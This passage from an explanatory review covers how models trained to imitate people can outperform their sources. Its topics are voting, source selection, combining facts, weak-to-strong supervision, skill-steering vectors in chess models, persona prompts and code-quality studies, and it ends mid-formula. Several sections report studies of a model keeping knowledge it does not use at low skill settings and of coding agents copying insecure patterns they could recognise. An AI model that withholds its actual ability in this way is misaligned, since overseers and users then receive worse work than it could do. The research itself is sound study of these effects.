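Abreu and colleagues could make that comparison because they created the sources themselves. In their experiment with invented facts, each false belief had a wrong entity of the right type, such as the wrong country, and the errors were independent across sources.

When 100 sources each knew only 20% of the facts, the trained model completed more than 80% of them correctly when it always chose its most likely answer. This is because, on a typical fact, about 20 sources agree on the correct answer, while the other 80 give many different false ones.

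The number of sources matters even if the amount of text stays the same, as it did in this experiment. With only five sources who each know 20% of the facts, there is a 33% chance that none of them knows a given fact. Often just one does, and the correct answer then has no more support than each of the four false ones. More text from the same five people would not help, because they would repeat their false beliefs, unlike the random slips in Proposition 3, which cancel out over one person's repeated attempts.

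### Independent and shared errors

These experiments are favourable to voting because the simulated errors are independent. Real errors often are not, and a standard formula from statistics gives an idea of how much this matters. Suppose n people estimate a number, their errors average out to zero in the long run and have variance σ², and any two people's errors have correlation c. The variance of their average error is then

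σ² × (c + (1 − c)/n)

As the group grows, the term containing n shrinks, but c, the correlation between people's errors, does not. If c is 0.25, the average of ten people's estimates has a typical error 57% as large as one person's, and averaging a million people's estimates only reduces that to 50%. Averaging also doesn't remove a bias that everyone shares.

Even Galton's crowd probably had a small shared bias. The median of the 787 guesses was nine pounds too high. Given how closely the guesses clustered, chance would typically move the median by only about three pounds if they were independent, which suggests that people tended to overestimate slightly. *Language models can generate superior text compared to their input*, a forum post that uses the ox to explain why a model can write better than its sources, instead attributes the whole error to random noise.

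The post also concludes that the wisdom of the crowd is a language model's ceiling. One reader replied that the post shows only that superhuman reasoning might be possible, since bias could account for most human error. The share due to bias surely varies by subject. Typing mistakes and arithmetic slips are fairly random, but popular myths are not. Abreu and colleagues do not expect voting always to work, because non-experts often share misconceptions about a topic.

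Psychologists recognised the same limit in their models of judges. Goldberg quotes a warning by Cronbach and Gleser that if judges share a misconception about some piece of evidence, a model of them will also give it the wrong weight. In a language model, a low temperature can make a shared error more frequent. If 60% of the relevant text repeats a myth, a model that matches its data repeats the myth 60% of the time, but a model that always picks the most likely answer repeats it every time. Copying makes this worse, since a mistake that 1,000 websites took from one article counts as much as 1,000 independent mistakes.

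### Whether this is only an ensemble effect

In machine learning, an ensemble is a group of models that vote or average their predictions, and it often outperforms its individual members. Some readers of the ChessFormer paper objected that "transcendence" is too grand a name for this familiar effect, and that nobody would say Galton's crowd had transcended its members. They also pointed out that the benefit disappeared for the strongest group of players.

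Zhang and colleagues agree about the mechanism and connect their result to earlier work on ensembles. They state that the result provides no evidence that a model can find solutions "that a human expert would be incapable of devising". They claim only that a low temperature removes errors, not that it produces new abstract reasoning.

The objection is right about how the improvement works, but imitation can still take a model above its best source. ChessFormer also differs from an ordinary ensemble, in which every member has to answer every question. Goldberg called using 29 psychologists for each patient "extremely inefficient" for this reason. In the middle of a game, ChessFormer usually faces a position that isn't in its training data and has to generalise from similar ones. This makes it more like Goldberg's regressions, which could judge patients the psychologist had never seen.

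Voting also limits a model's best work, because it removes rare good ideas along with rare mistakes. Suppose only 2% of players would find a brilliant move, and a weaker move is more popular. A model sampling at a temperature of 1 has an 18% chance of playing the brilliant move at least once in ten attempts, while a model that always takes the top choice will never play it.

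## How models choose among sources and combine what they know

Voting fails when most sources share a mistake. A model can still do well if the best-informed people write most of the text on each subject, because it then gives their answers the most weight. In that case, the model can outperform every one of its sources, even at a temperature of 1.

### Choosing the right source for each question

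Abreu and colleagues call this mechanism skill selection. Suppose that a botanist and a geologist wrote all of a model's training text. Each is right 90% of the time on their own subject and 30% of the time on the other's, and each wrote 80% of the text on their own subject. On a botany question, a model that matches this data gives the botanist's answer with probability 0.8 and the geologist's with probability 0.2. Its chance of being right is

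0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78

The same holds for geology. On a test split equally between the two subjects, the model scores 78%, while each specialist averages 60%. If both specialists had written equally about both subjects, the model would also have scored 60%, as Proposition 1 predicts. If each had written only 20% of the text on their own subject, the model would have scored 42%, lower than either specialist.

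A low temperature can strengthen the effect. If each specialist always gives the same answer to the same question, the botanist's answer is the most common one on every botany question. A model that always picks the most common answer then scores 90%.

Theorem 2.1 of the paper gives a condition that must hold whenever a model beats two sources, a and b. Let g(a|x) be the probability that a text with input x came from source a, and let rₓ(fₐ) be a's expected score on that input. The model can beat both sources only if

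E[ (rₓ(fₐ) − rₓ(f_b)) × (g(a|x) − g(b|x)) ] > 0

where E is the average over the test. On balance, the source that is better at an input must also be the one that writes about it more. In the example, the two differences are both 0.6 on botany and both −0.6 on geology, so the average product is 0.36.

The proof adds the model's leads over the two sources. The model differs from source a only when it gives b's answer, so its lead over a is the average of g(b|x) × (rₓ(f_b) − rₓ(fₐ)). Similarly, its lead over b is the average of g(a|x) × (rₓ(fₐ) − rₓ(f_b)). For the model to beat both sources, both leads must be positive, so their sum, which is the expression in the theorem, must be positive too.

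But meeting the condition does not guarantee success. Suppose the botanist is also the better geologist, scoring 80% on geology to the geologist's 70%, and each writes half the text on geology. The average product is still positive, at 0.18, because the botanist writes most of the text on botany. But the model scores 76.5%, below the 85% the botanist would score alone, since no weighting can beat a source that is best at every subject.

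Abreu and colleagues tested selection with the same kind of invented facts as in their voting experiment. They divided about 54,500 facts into 5,000 topics and gave each simulated source knowledge of 1% or 10% of the total. When a source wrote about a person or place, it included each relevant fact with probability

p = αs + (1 − α)

where s is the source's accuracy on that topic and α measures how closely it keeps to what it knows. At α = 1, a source never writes about a topic on which it is always wrong. At α = 0.8, it includes a fifth of its false beliefs about such a topic. That is a lot of false text, since a source that knows 1% of the topics perfectly and nothing about the rest would be right in only about 5% of its statements.

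With enough sources, the trained model reached nearly perfect accuracy at both levels of knowledge, and accuracy rose with α. But the experiment probably doesn't isolate selection. The paper presents selection as the remedy for misconceptions many people share, yet each source appears to have had its own random false beliefs, as in the voting experiment, so some of the accuracy may come from errors cancelling out. A test in which all the non-experts believed the same falsehood would be more convincing.

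Selection also depends on who writes about a subject. In *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, the economist Tom Cunningham (2023) pointed out that on some subjects, such as conspiracy theories and pseudoscience, the people who say the most are the least accurate. When he asked GPT-4 in 2023 about the characteristics of Virgos, it listed them as facts, because most people who write about Virgos believe in astrology. He also suspected that fine-tuning on answers from paid non-experts improves most test results but makes the model give less weight to the few people who know a niche subject well.

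### Combining facts from different sources

Selection can only repeat answers that some source would have given. Cunningham uses a small algebraic example to show how imitation can go further. Each question asks for the total of three unknown numbers, some of them with the sign reversed. Suppose the numbers are 5, 2 and 1. One person has learned that the total is 8, and that it is 4 when the second number's sign is reversed, so they can infer that the second number is 2. Another has learned that the total is 8, and that it is 6 when the third number's sign is reversed, so they can infer that the third number is 1. Neither can be sure of the total when both signs are reversed. A model that fits both people's records can infer both numbers and correctly answer 2, which nobody had written down.

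Abreu and colleagues call this "skill generalization", and they tested whether a language model does it with facts. One source might give the name of a film's screenwriter, and another might give the award that writer won. Answering the question "Which award did the film's screenwriter win?" requires both facts. This is called a two-hop question because it links two facts through an unnamed person or thing.

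In this experiment, each source knew a single topic and wrote only true statements about it. The researchers trained a one-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2 on 6 million paragraphs of single facts. They added 80,000 two-hop sentences to teach the model the format, but each linked two facts from the same source's topic. The test questions linked facts from two different topics, so no single source could have answered them.

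| Method | Accuracy on questions no source could answer |
| --- | --- |
| Guessing the most common answer of the right kind | 20% |
| Standard training | 34% |
| More varied phrasing of the single facts | 37% |
| Writing out the intermediate step | over 60% |

The guessing baseline is high because some answers are common. If one award appears far more often than the others, always naming it will often be right. If the trained model got every question that guessing gets right, it would have answered only about 18% of the rest correctly, even though it could complete nearly all the single facts. Rephrasing the two-hop sentences made no difference, and in preliminary tests larger models did little better.

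Written steps help because each one only requires the model to select a fact that some source supplied, rather than combine several. When asked directly for the award, the model has to identify the screenwriter and look up the award internally, without writing the name in between. If it writes the name first, the next step is a question about that person's award, which one of the sources could have answered. With near-perfect recall of single facts, the model should still have scored much higher than 60%, so it must have had some other difficulty, perhaps in retrieving facts in a different format from the one it learned them in.

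The paper also explains why a model might learn to combine facts at all, since it could simply memorise the two-hop sentences. Memorising them requires one table entry per sentence. Combining requires a table of single facts plus some fixed cost for looking things up twice. If training favours the simplest solution that fits the data, the model should combine facts once

number of two-hop sentences ≥ number of single facts + cost of combining

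Here there were 80,000 two-hop sentences and about 54,500 single facts, which the model had to learn anyway. Its accuracy also rose steadily as the researchers added two-hop sentences. But it would have scored far above 34% if it had fully adopted the simpler solution. The argument concerns idealised lookup tables, and a real network seems to learn a mixture of combining, memorising and guessing.

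Examples outside the laboratory were scarce when Cunningham wrote his essay. He suggested that a model might translate between two languages even if no one person speaks both, but he knew of no test that confirmed it. He cited work in which GPT-3 answered questions fairly well in Catalan, which made up only 0.02% of its training text. It had presumably learned many of the facts from text in other languages, so it may have given some answers that no Catalan speaker knew.

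### Students that outperform their teachers

A model can also do better than a source because of what it learned before it saw that source's work. Researchers study this by training a strong model, the student, on answers from a weaker model, the teacher. If the student is more accurate than the teacher after training, they call the result weak-to-strong generalization.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the experiment at OpenAI. They wanted to know how people might one day supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and used the weak teacher as a stand-in for the human. They first fine-tuned a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. Then they fine-tuned a large base model on those labels, mistakes included. Finally, they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could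 do with perfect supervision. They summarised the outcome as the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

where each term is a test score and the ceiling is the large model trained on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60, the student 75 and the ceiling 90, the PGR is 0.5. A student that only matches its teacher gets 0.

The tasks were 22 language datasets, a set of chess puzzles, and predicting which ChatGPT response people would prefer. On the language tasks, GPT-4 with a teacher at about the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half the gap, and nearly 80% when the researchers added a loss term that encouraged confident predictions. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), a summary for general readers, reports that GPT-4 was right even on hard problems that its teacher got wrong. Results were much poorer for predicting preferences, and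 no method worked well on every task. In a follow-up, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried several modifications and found that only a version of the confidence term showed possible signs of a consistent benefit.

Burns and colleagues explained the improvement by saying that the teacher only has to "elicit what the strong model already knows". GPT-4 had already learned in its first training to tell a positive review from a negative one, for instance, and the labels mostly indicated which of its many abilities to use. They acknowledged that the experiment is easier than the problem it represents, because the first training included a great deal of text by people who could do these tasks. This also limits what the result implies about exceeding training data, since the source of the latest labels, which the student outperformed, supplied only a tiny part of its training data.

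### Why the student does better

Later work offers two kinds of explanation. One is that the student filters out the teacher's errors, much as averaging does. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) relates the student's gain to its misfit, which is how far its predictions still differ from the teacher's labels after training. Under idealised conditions, with error measured as an average squared distance,

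student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

If the teacher's error is 10 and the misfit between student and teacher is 4, the student's error is at most 6. This holds if the student can represent the correct answers, if any blend of two solutions available to it is also available, and if it fits the teacher as closely as it can. The student then ends up at the solution closest to the teacher's, within a set that also contains the correct one. A student flexible enough to copy every mistake has zero misfit, so it does not improve on the teacher.

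Several papers from 2026 examine why the student doesn't simply copy the teacher's mistakes. In *What Makes a Strong Model?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed linear regression trained in small steps. The student learns the strongest patterns in the data first, and can recover them while damping the noise that the teacher picked up in its own training. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) showed that a student can beat its teacher even if it has the same capacity and trains by the same rule until it fits its labels exactly. In their simplest setting, this depends on the number of labels. With too few, the student has too little information, and with too many it reproduces the teacher's noise. They cite a large study of language models that found the same pattern, where adding teacher labels eventually drove the student's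 advantage towards zero.

The student's gain over its teacher can be large. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) found conditions in a simple type of network under which the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error to a tenth cuts the student's to about a hundredth. They also found conditions under which the improvement is smaller or absent.

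Burns and colleagues proposed the other explanation, and Awano and Suzuki (2026) worked it out mathematically for small networks in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. In their model, the first training has already narrowed each task down to a few of the many directions in which inputs can vary. The student needs the teacher's labels only to find the right direction among those few. The number of labels needed grows roughly as s^1.5, where s is the number of candidate directions, however many directions there are in total. With 100 candidates among 10,000 directions, and ignoring constants, that is about 1,000 labels, compared with a theoretical minimum of about 10,000 for a learner without this narrowing.

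These explanations are compatible, but they imply different things about whether a model can exceed its data. Filtering removes noise, which makes the model more accurate than any of its sources. In elicitation, the model applies accurate knowledge from one part of its training data to another. The GPT-4 result probably owes more to elicitation, because a small model's mistakes tend to fall on the harder examples rather than at random, and Burns and colleagues warn that such errors are much harder to remove than uniform ones. The mathematical papers all study models far simpler than GPT-4, so they show that each mechanism can work, but not how much each contributes in practice.

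### Filtering the teacher's labels

If some of the teacher's labels are wrong, an obvious improvement is to discard the doubtful ones. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to use the teacher's internal activations, the numbers the teacher computes while producing an answer, to estimate whether a label is correct. They kept the labels rated most likely to be correct and compared them with equal numbers of unfiltered teacher labels and correct labels. The models came from two open families, Alibaba's Qwen3 and the earlier OLMo 2. The table shows the percentage of test questions answered correctly.

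| Task and student | Teacher | Student before training | Unfiltered labels | Filtered labels | Correct labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge, Qwen3-14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| General knowledge, OLMo2-13B | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Competition mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 4.3 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Chess puzzles, Qwen3-14B | 6.9 | 0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |
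| Chess puzzles, OLMo2-13B | 28.5 | 0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |

On general knowledge and mathematics, the students were already better than their teachers before any training. In the first row, the untrained student would have a PGR of 78%. A high PGR can therefore exaggerate the teacher's contribution, and Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead measure how much of the improvement from correct labels each method achieves. By that measure, filtering raised OLMo2-13B on general knowledge from 12% to 96%, but it raised the mathematics student only from 84% to 91%, because unfiltered labels already worked well in mathematics.

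The chess result for Qwen3-14B is the most surprising, since filtered labels from a very weak teacher worked better than correct ones. Most of the advantage came from the choice of puzzles. The student still scored 43.6% when trained on the same puzzles with the official solutions in place of the teacher's moves. The filter favoured easier puzzles, but difficulty alone can't explain the advantage, because unfiltered puzzles of matching difficulty gave 35.9%, slightly worse than puzzles chosen at random. About 5% of the retained moves differed from the official solution, and Stockfish often rated those moves higher.

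The researchers then trained a chain of Qwen3 models, in which each student became the teacher of a larger one. The last model, again Qwen3-14B, solved 48.2% of the puzzles. But the filter has to learn from examples with known answers, although these can come from a different dataset. It worked on new datasets with the same format, such as other multiple-choice exams, but was less reliable when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. It also left a large gap for OLMo2-13B on chess.

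### Cunningham's five routes

Cunningham lists five ways in which a model that imitates people could beat them: noise, specialization, interpolation, priors and tacit knowledge. The first three correspond closely to the three mechanisms of Abreu and colleagues, who cite his essay. Noise matches the voting effect, specialization matches selection, and interpolation matches combination.

Priors are the assumptions a learner brings to its data. Two learners can draw different conclusions from the same records if one assumes smooth trends and the other assumes cycles. Abreu and colleagues' account of combination depends on priors because they assume that training favours simple solutions, though they do not list priors as a separate mechanism. Weak-to-strong generalization is another example, because the student's earlier training gives it better priors than its teacher has.

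Their taxonomy has no category for tacit knowledge. People can often recognise a persuasive paragraph or an attractive picture without being able to produce one or say what makes it good. If a model learns to predict those judgements, a developer can search for the output with the highest predicted rating. Cunningham's example is a model trained on people's ratings of summaries. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time, although he cautions that the human writers may not have been trying to produce what the raters wanted. This method goes beyond strict imitation because the model is trained on people's evaluations as well as their writing.

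He also grades superhuman performance by the human benchmark it beats: the average person, everyone's averaged answer, the best person overall (as in transcendence) or the best person on each question. He thinks removing noise and combining specialists' expertise can easily beat the first three, but beating the best person on each question requires interpolation, better priors or tacit knowledge. The model in the two-hop experiment did this on some questions, answering correctly where every source would have failed.

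### Skills that no source has

Abreu and colleagues say that their taxonomy leaves out what they call skill discovery. Selection requires a source that has the answer and combination requires sources that have its parts, so neither explains how a model could acquire a chess strategy that no player in its data had used, even in part. Programs have found such strategies by playing against themselves, but Cunningham does not count this as imitation because the program learns from whether it won.

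Cunningham does describe one way imitation alone might lead to a discovery. Suppose a model trains on centuries of astronomical records, and the planets follow a cycle that no astronomer has noticed. The model would have to learn the cycle to predict the records well. If a user asked where Venus will be on 16 June, the model would answer as an astronomer would, without using the cycle. If the user instead gave it the beginning of an observation report, "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", it would predict the observation itself and could be more accurate than any astronomer. He knew of no clear case in which a language model had beaten people in this way.

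## How models represent skill levels and can be steered to higher ones

In Cunningham's Venus example, the same model gives a better answer when the text before it looks like an observation report. The skill shown in the preceding text has a similar effect, because to predict what comes next, a model that imitates well has to estimate how skilled the author is.

Suppose half the games in a chess dataset come from strong players, who blunder on 2% of their moves, and half from weak players, who blunder on 10%. Before a player has moved, the best estimate of the chance of a blunder is 6%. Now suppose the player has made 20 moves without a blunder. A strong player does this 67% of the time and a weak one 12% of the time, so this player is probably strong, with a probability of about 0.85. The best estimate for the next move is then

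0.85 × 0.02 + 0.15 × 0.10 ≈ 0.03

If the player had instead blundered on the very first move, the estimate for the next one would be about 9%. A model that always predicted 6% would have a higher loss, so training favours a model that estimates skill, even if the data contains no ratings. In general, with s standing for the skill level,

p(y|x) = Σₛ p(s|x) p(y|s, x)

This is the mixture from Proposition 1, except that the weights now depend on the context. At a temperature of 1, the model in this example blunders almost three times as often after one bad move as after 20 good ones. Its own moves become part of the context, so sampling one bad move makes further blunders more likely. The same effect can help, since a context that resembles the best source's work shifts the weight towards that source.

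### A chess model that estimates ratings

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) gave the first controlled demonstration of this. He trained two small models, with 25 million and 50 million parameters, to predict the next character in the text of 16 million Lichess games. The text contained the moves but not the players' ratings.

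He then used linear probes to look for the ratings inside the models. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. If it can predict a fact from them, the activations contain that fact in an easily readable form. For the larger model, a probe distinguished players rated below 1,550 from those rated above 2,050 with 90.5% accuracy. A probe on the same network with random weights reached 69.3%, so part of the accuracy comes from the moves themselves rather than from anything the model learned.

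A probe can't show whether the model uses the information. To test this, Karvonen averaged the model's activations over 2,000 games by high-rated players, did the same for 2,000 games by low-rated players, and subtracted the second average from the first. He could then add the resulting skill vector to the model's activations during play, or subtract it from them. Each version of the model played 5,000 games against the weakest level of Stockfish, rated roughly 1,300. Some games started normally and others after 20 random moves. The table shows the percentage of points won, with a draw counting as half a win.

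| Model and start of game | Unmodified | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 million parameters, normal | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| 50 million parameters, random moves | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |
| 25 million parameters, normal | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 |
| 25 million parameters, random moves | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 |

Random moves look like terrible play, so the model continues the game as a weak player would. When Karvonen applied his skill probe to 4,000 games with random openings, it classified 99.4% of them as low-skill. That result alone is weak evidence, because the probe had only two labels, "low" and "high", and these positions are unusual in other ways too. Stronger evidence is that adding the skill vector, which came from ordinary games, restored a good deal of the model's strength.

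In normal games there was little lost performance to restore. Under the usual rating formula, the larger model's results correspond to a rating of about 1,440, while the average game in its training data was rated 1,690. The model was weaker than its data because of its own limited ability, and a higher estimate of the player's skill couldn't fix that. The ChessFormer models are the same size and never got far beyond 1,500, which makes size a more plausible explanation for their limit. Adding the vector raised the rating by about 20 points in normal games and about 230 after random moves. Subtracting it in normal games lowered the rating by almost 500.

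### What remains at a low skill setting

A model set to play badly may lack the information it needs to find a better move, or may have that information and not use it. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) investigated this with Maia-2, a model that predicts human chess moves from the position and the players' ratings. The ratings act as a skill setting with 11 levels, from below 1,100 to 2,000 and above. The researchers collected about 1.15 million positions where Maia-2 blunders at the lowest setting, switches to Stockfish's best move at some higher setting, and doesn't switch back.

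They first trained probes for 172 yes-or-no facts about a position. Most concern whether the piece on a particular square has more attackers than defenders, and the rest cover forks, pins, king safety and similar concepts. The probes were about 96% accurate on average, compared with 50% for guessing, and accuracy typically varied by only about half a percentage point across the skill settings. Probes trained at the highest setting were still about 93% accurate at the lowest. For example, Maia-2 still encodes the threat to a beginner's queen when it predicts that the beginner will leave the queen to be taken.

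The researchers then tried to get better moves out of the low settings. In one experiment, they retrained only the output layer, which converts the model's final internal state into move probabilities. They trained a separate output layer for each of the 71 concepts with enough suitable positions. In another, they amplified internal features associated with the relevant concept, without any retraining. The table shows how often each version chose the best move, in percent.

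| Skill setting | Unmodified | Amplified features | Retrained output layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 1,200 | 14.4 | 42.7 | 82.8 |
| 1,200–1,399 | 44.3 | 57.3 | 85.4 |
| 1,400–1,599 | 62.1 | 69.8 | 87.0 |
| 1,600–1,799 | 77.9 | 81.9 | 88.3 |
| 1,800–1,999 | 89.4 | 90.7 | 91.2 |

Amplifying randomly chosen features had almost no effect, with a result of 16.3% at the lowest settings. An output layer trained only on internal states from the highest setting reached 80.0% at the lowest settings, so the information needed for the better move must take nearly the same form at every setting.

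The results are less general than the jump from 14.4% to 82.8% suggests. Jiao and colleagues chose positions that Maia-2 already solves at its highest setting, and took the target moves from that setting. The experiment could therefore recover an ability the model already had, but could not show the model playing above its best. The concepts also describe only the current board, so the study can't show whether the model still plans several moves ahead at the low settings.

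The retrained layers may also have had more help than a player gets. Each was trained and tested on positions where the best move deals with one known concept. A layer trained on threats to a certain square can do well by favouring moves that rescue the piece there, without judging whether that threat is the one that matters. Much of the difference between weak and strong players may lie in noticing which threat matters, and the choice of positions partly does this for the layer. On positions involving other concepts, the retrained layers did worse on average than the unmodified model at every level from 1,200 up.

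Even so, the stable probes are good evidence that Maia-2 keeps most of this knowledge at a low skill setting. Yudkowsky compared a model to an actress who can play someone less capable than herself. At its lowest setting, Maia-2 seems closer to that actress than to a model that has only learned how often beginners blunder. Jiao and colleagues do not claim that language models work the same way.

### Code written after flawed code

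The same idea can be tested on language models with computer code, because researchers can check whether a program works. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen et al., 2021) tested it on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs. Codex wrote worse code when the prompt contained subtle bugs than when it didn't, even if the prompt told it to write correct code, and this gap was larger for larger models. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) notes in a review of such cases that the larger models still wrote more correct code overall. It attributes the gap to the training data, where buggy code tends to precede more buggy code, so a model that imitates the data better reproduces this pattern more closely.

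Bugs in a prompt can also make the task harder. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023), models had to finish partly written functions that contained a potential bug. On one set of problems, the share they got right on the first attempt fell from between 41% and 55% without the bug to at most about 3% with it. In the failures the researchers read, the model had often written the same continuation as it would have for the correct code. In other cases it had changed its approach but failed to work around the bug. Neither kind of failure is what one would expect if the model were imitating a programmer it had inferred to be careless.

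Current models are much better programmers, but existing code still strongly influences them. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave five coding agents, including ones based on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, 20 tasks in real C and C++ projects. In each task, the agent had to fill in missing code where a careless version would have a known memory-safety flaw. The researchers prepared two copies of each project, one in which similar code elsewhere was mostly secure and one in which it was mostly insecure. The share of secure solutions was on average 35 percentage points lower in the insecure copies. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%.

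When the researchers asked the agents to review their own insecure code, the agents identified the vulnerability 70% of the time. As with Maia-2, their output was worse than their knowledge allowed. Warnings to be careful with existing code, or to follow good security practice, only partly closed the gap.

It is less clear that the agents inferred a low skill level. If they had, any sign of carelessness in the project should have made their code less secure. In a second experiment, the agents wrote new web applications in a folder next to finished, unrelated ones. Insecure applications in the folder lowered the share of new applications that were correct and secure by 3.4 percentage points on average, and secure ones raised it by 4.4. But insecure applications made little difference when their flaws could not occur in the new application. This suggests that the agents copied specific patterns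 rather than lowering their general standard. When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to explain their insecure choices, 76.5% of the answers cited similar code elsewhere in the project, although a model's explanation of its own output may not be accurate.

### Asking for expert work

If context affects quality, telling a model that it is an expert might improve its answers. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested this with nine open models on 27 tasks in mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge. Depending on the model and the kind of expert, the prompt helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the tasks. In the best case, Llama 3.1 70B improved on 37% of the tasks and got worse on none.

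Other results from the same study don't fit neatly with the idea that models infer a skill level and match it. Telling a model its name or favourite colour could lower its accuracy by almost 30 points. Statements about education had inconsistent effects, although a model that matches a stated skill level should do better when told it is a graduate than when told it left school after primary school.

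Roles also seem to do more harm than good, much like Karvonen's vector in normal games. *PerMix-RLVR* (Oh, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested a model on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, in roles ranging from mathematicians to kindergarteners. The model averaged 42.5% across the roles, with 28.6% for the worst and 46.0% for the best. The best role scored only 3.5 points above the average, and some of that gap is probably luck, since the best role's score is the highest of many.

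Later training can make roles matter less. Oh and colleagues analyse reinforcement learning with a verifier in which the training prompts include many different roles. If a model solves a problem with probability μ in a given role before this training, then in their idealised model it solves it afterwards with probability

kμ / (kμ + 1 − μ)

where k is larger the further the training lets the model move from its starting point. With k = 10, a role that solved the problem 30% of the time rises to 81%, and one that solved it 50% of the time rises to 91%, so the gap between them halves. In the experiment, this training raised the worst role on MATH500 from 28.6% to 41.0% and the best from 46.0% to 48.6%. Ordinary reinforcement learning, without roles in the prompts, raised the worst to only 34.0%. Expert prompts are therefore probably less useful for a model that has had a lot of training on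 checkable problems.

On open-ended tasks, assigning a model a role changes the kind of answer it gives more than the answer's accuracy. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) took requests from real conversations in which users had assigned a role, and ran each request on eight models with and without the role. Another language model graded the answers against checklists. The role raised scores for expert depth by 7.7 points for GPT-5.4 and by 18 to 20 points for four Qwen3.5 models, but did not raise them for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It lowered all eight models' scores for following explicit instructions, such as those about format and length, by 17 to 30 points. The depth scores come from an automatic grader, which may give credit for specialist vocabulary and caveats that a real specialist would find unnecessary.

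Asking directly for the desired quality can also work. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, one sentence asking for good security practice substantially improved the web applications that agents wrote in an empty folder.

### Quality labels, source tags and filtering

A prompt can get better work from a model only if the model has learned to connect the prompt's wording with quality. Developers can teach this connection by labeling each training text with its source or an indicator of its quality, such as a rating. The model then learns a separate distribution for each label, and the user can ask for the best one. This works in chess for Maia-2, whose training games came with ratings. On a selected set of positions, its accuracy rises from 14.4% at the lowest rating settings to 89.4% near the top with no change to its weights, though the selection exaggerates the difference.

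In the earlier example of the botanist and the geologist, adding a source tag for the botanist raises the model's accuracy on botany questions from 78% to 90%. With the same tag, its accuracy on geology questions is 30%, because it reproduces the botanist's guesses about rocks. A label helps only if it correlates with accuracy on the question being asked, which may be one reason why a general claim to expertise helps so little.

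Developers can instead filter out the weaker text, which is simpler but also loses whatever else that text could teach. If only 1% of a collection meets the standard, a filtered model trains on just that 1%, while a model trained with quality labels can learn grammar and facts from the whole collection and still imitate the top 1% on request. Filtering can help when the bad examples teach little of use, as with the doubtful teacher labels that Uzunoğlu and colleagues discarded.

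For code, the case for filtering training data is plausible but less direct. *Investigating The Smells of LLM Generated Code* (2025) found that "code smells", which are signs of poor design in programs that may otherwise work, correlated strongly between model-written and human code. The study suggests training on cleaner examples. But the correlation alone doesn't show that the training data caused the smells, because some tasks may lead both people and models to write clumsy solutions.

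Removing known mistakes may also not be enough. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) found that code models reproduced known bugs more often than they produced the fixes, although their training data contained more of the fixes overall. This may be partly because the bugs resemble common coding habits, so a model could produce them without having seen the particular faulty line. An earlier study by Asare and colleagues, summarised in the review *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), found a similar pattern in Copilot, GitHub's programming assistant. Where a human programmer had once introduced a vulnerability, Copilot repeated it about 33% of the time and wrote the fix about 25% of the time.

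### Asking for more than the data contains

A user might ask for a rating of 3,000 from a model that has learned what ratings of 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 mean. No training example had the label 3,000, so the output depends on how the network extrapolates. It might continue the trend towards better moves, treat 3,000 the same as 2,000, or stop producing sensible moves.

The chess results are not very encouraging. When Karvonen made the skill vector too large, the model produced illegal moves and random characters. He therefore used only strengths at which more than 98% of moves stayed legal, and in normal games the larger model improved from 69.6% to 72.3%. That gain may be slightly overstated, because he reported the best of several settings. Maia-2 has no setting above its top category, which covers everyone rated 2,000 or more, and its retrained output layers learned from moves the model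 already made in that category.

Neither study tested the question directly, though. Karvonen's model was weaker than the average player in its data, so it had no unused ability for a larger vector to bring out. A better test would be to train a model large enough to play at 2,000 on rating-labeled games by players rated up to 1,500, and then prompt it with a 2,000 label. If it played better than the best player in the data, and better than it did with the 1,500 label at the same temperature, it would have learned something about how play changes as ratings rise, not just how players at each rating play.

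Skill labels can help a model exceed its sources without extrapolation. If a user asks for the highest level in the data and lowers the temperature, the model favors the moves the best players make most often. The gain may be small, though, if strong players' games contain as little noise as the ChessFormer results suggest.

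## How average, peak and reliable performance are measured

Changing a model's prompt or temperature can improve its average output. Its best output and its consistency may improve by different amounts, or even get worse, so evaluators measure all three separately.

### Two models with the same average

Suppose two models attempt every task in a test ten times, and both succeed on 50% of their attempts. One always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the rest. The other solves every task on five of its ten attempts.

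| Measure | Always solves the same half | Solves every task half the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average success | 50% | 50% |
| At least one of ten attempts succeeds (pass@10) | 50% | 99.9% |
| All ten attempts succeed (pass^10) | 50% | 0.1% |

Let p be a model's chance of solving a particular task in one attempt. If attempts are independent, then

average = E[p]

pass@k = E[1 − (1 − p)ᵏ]

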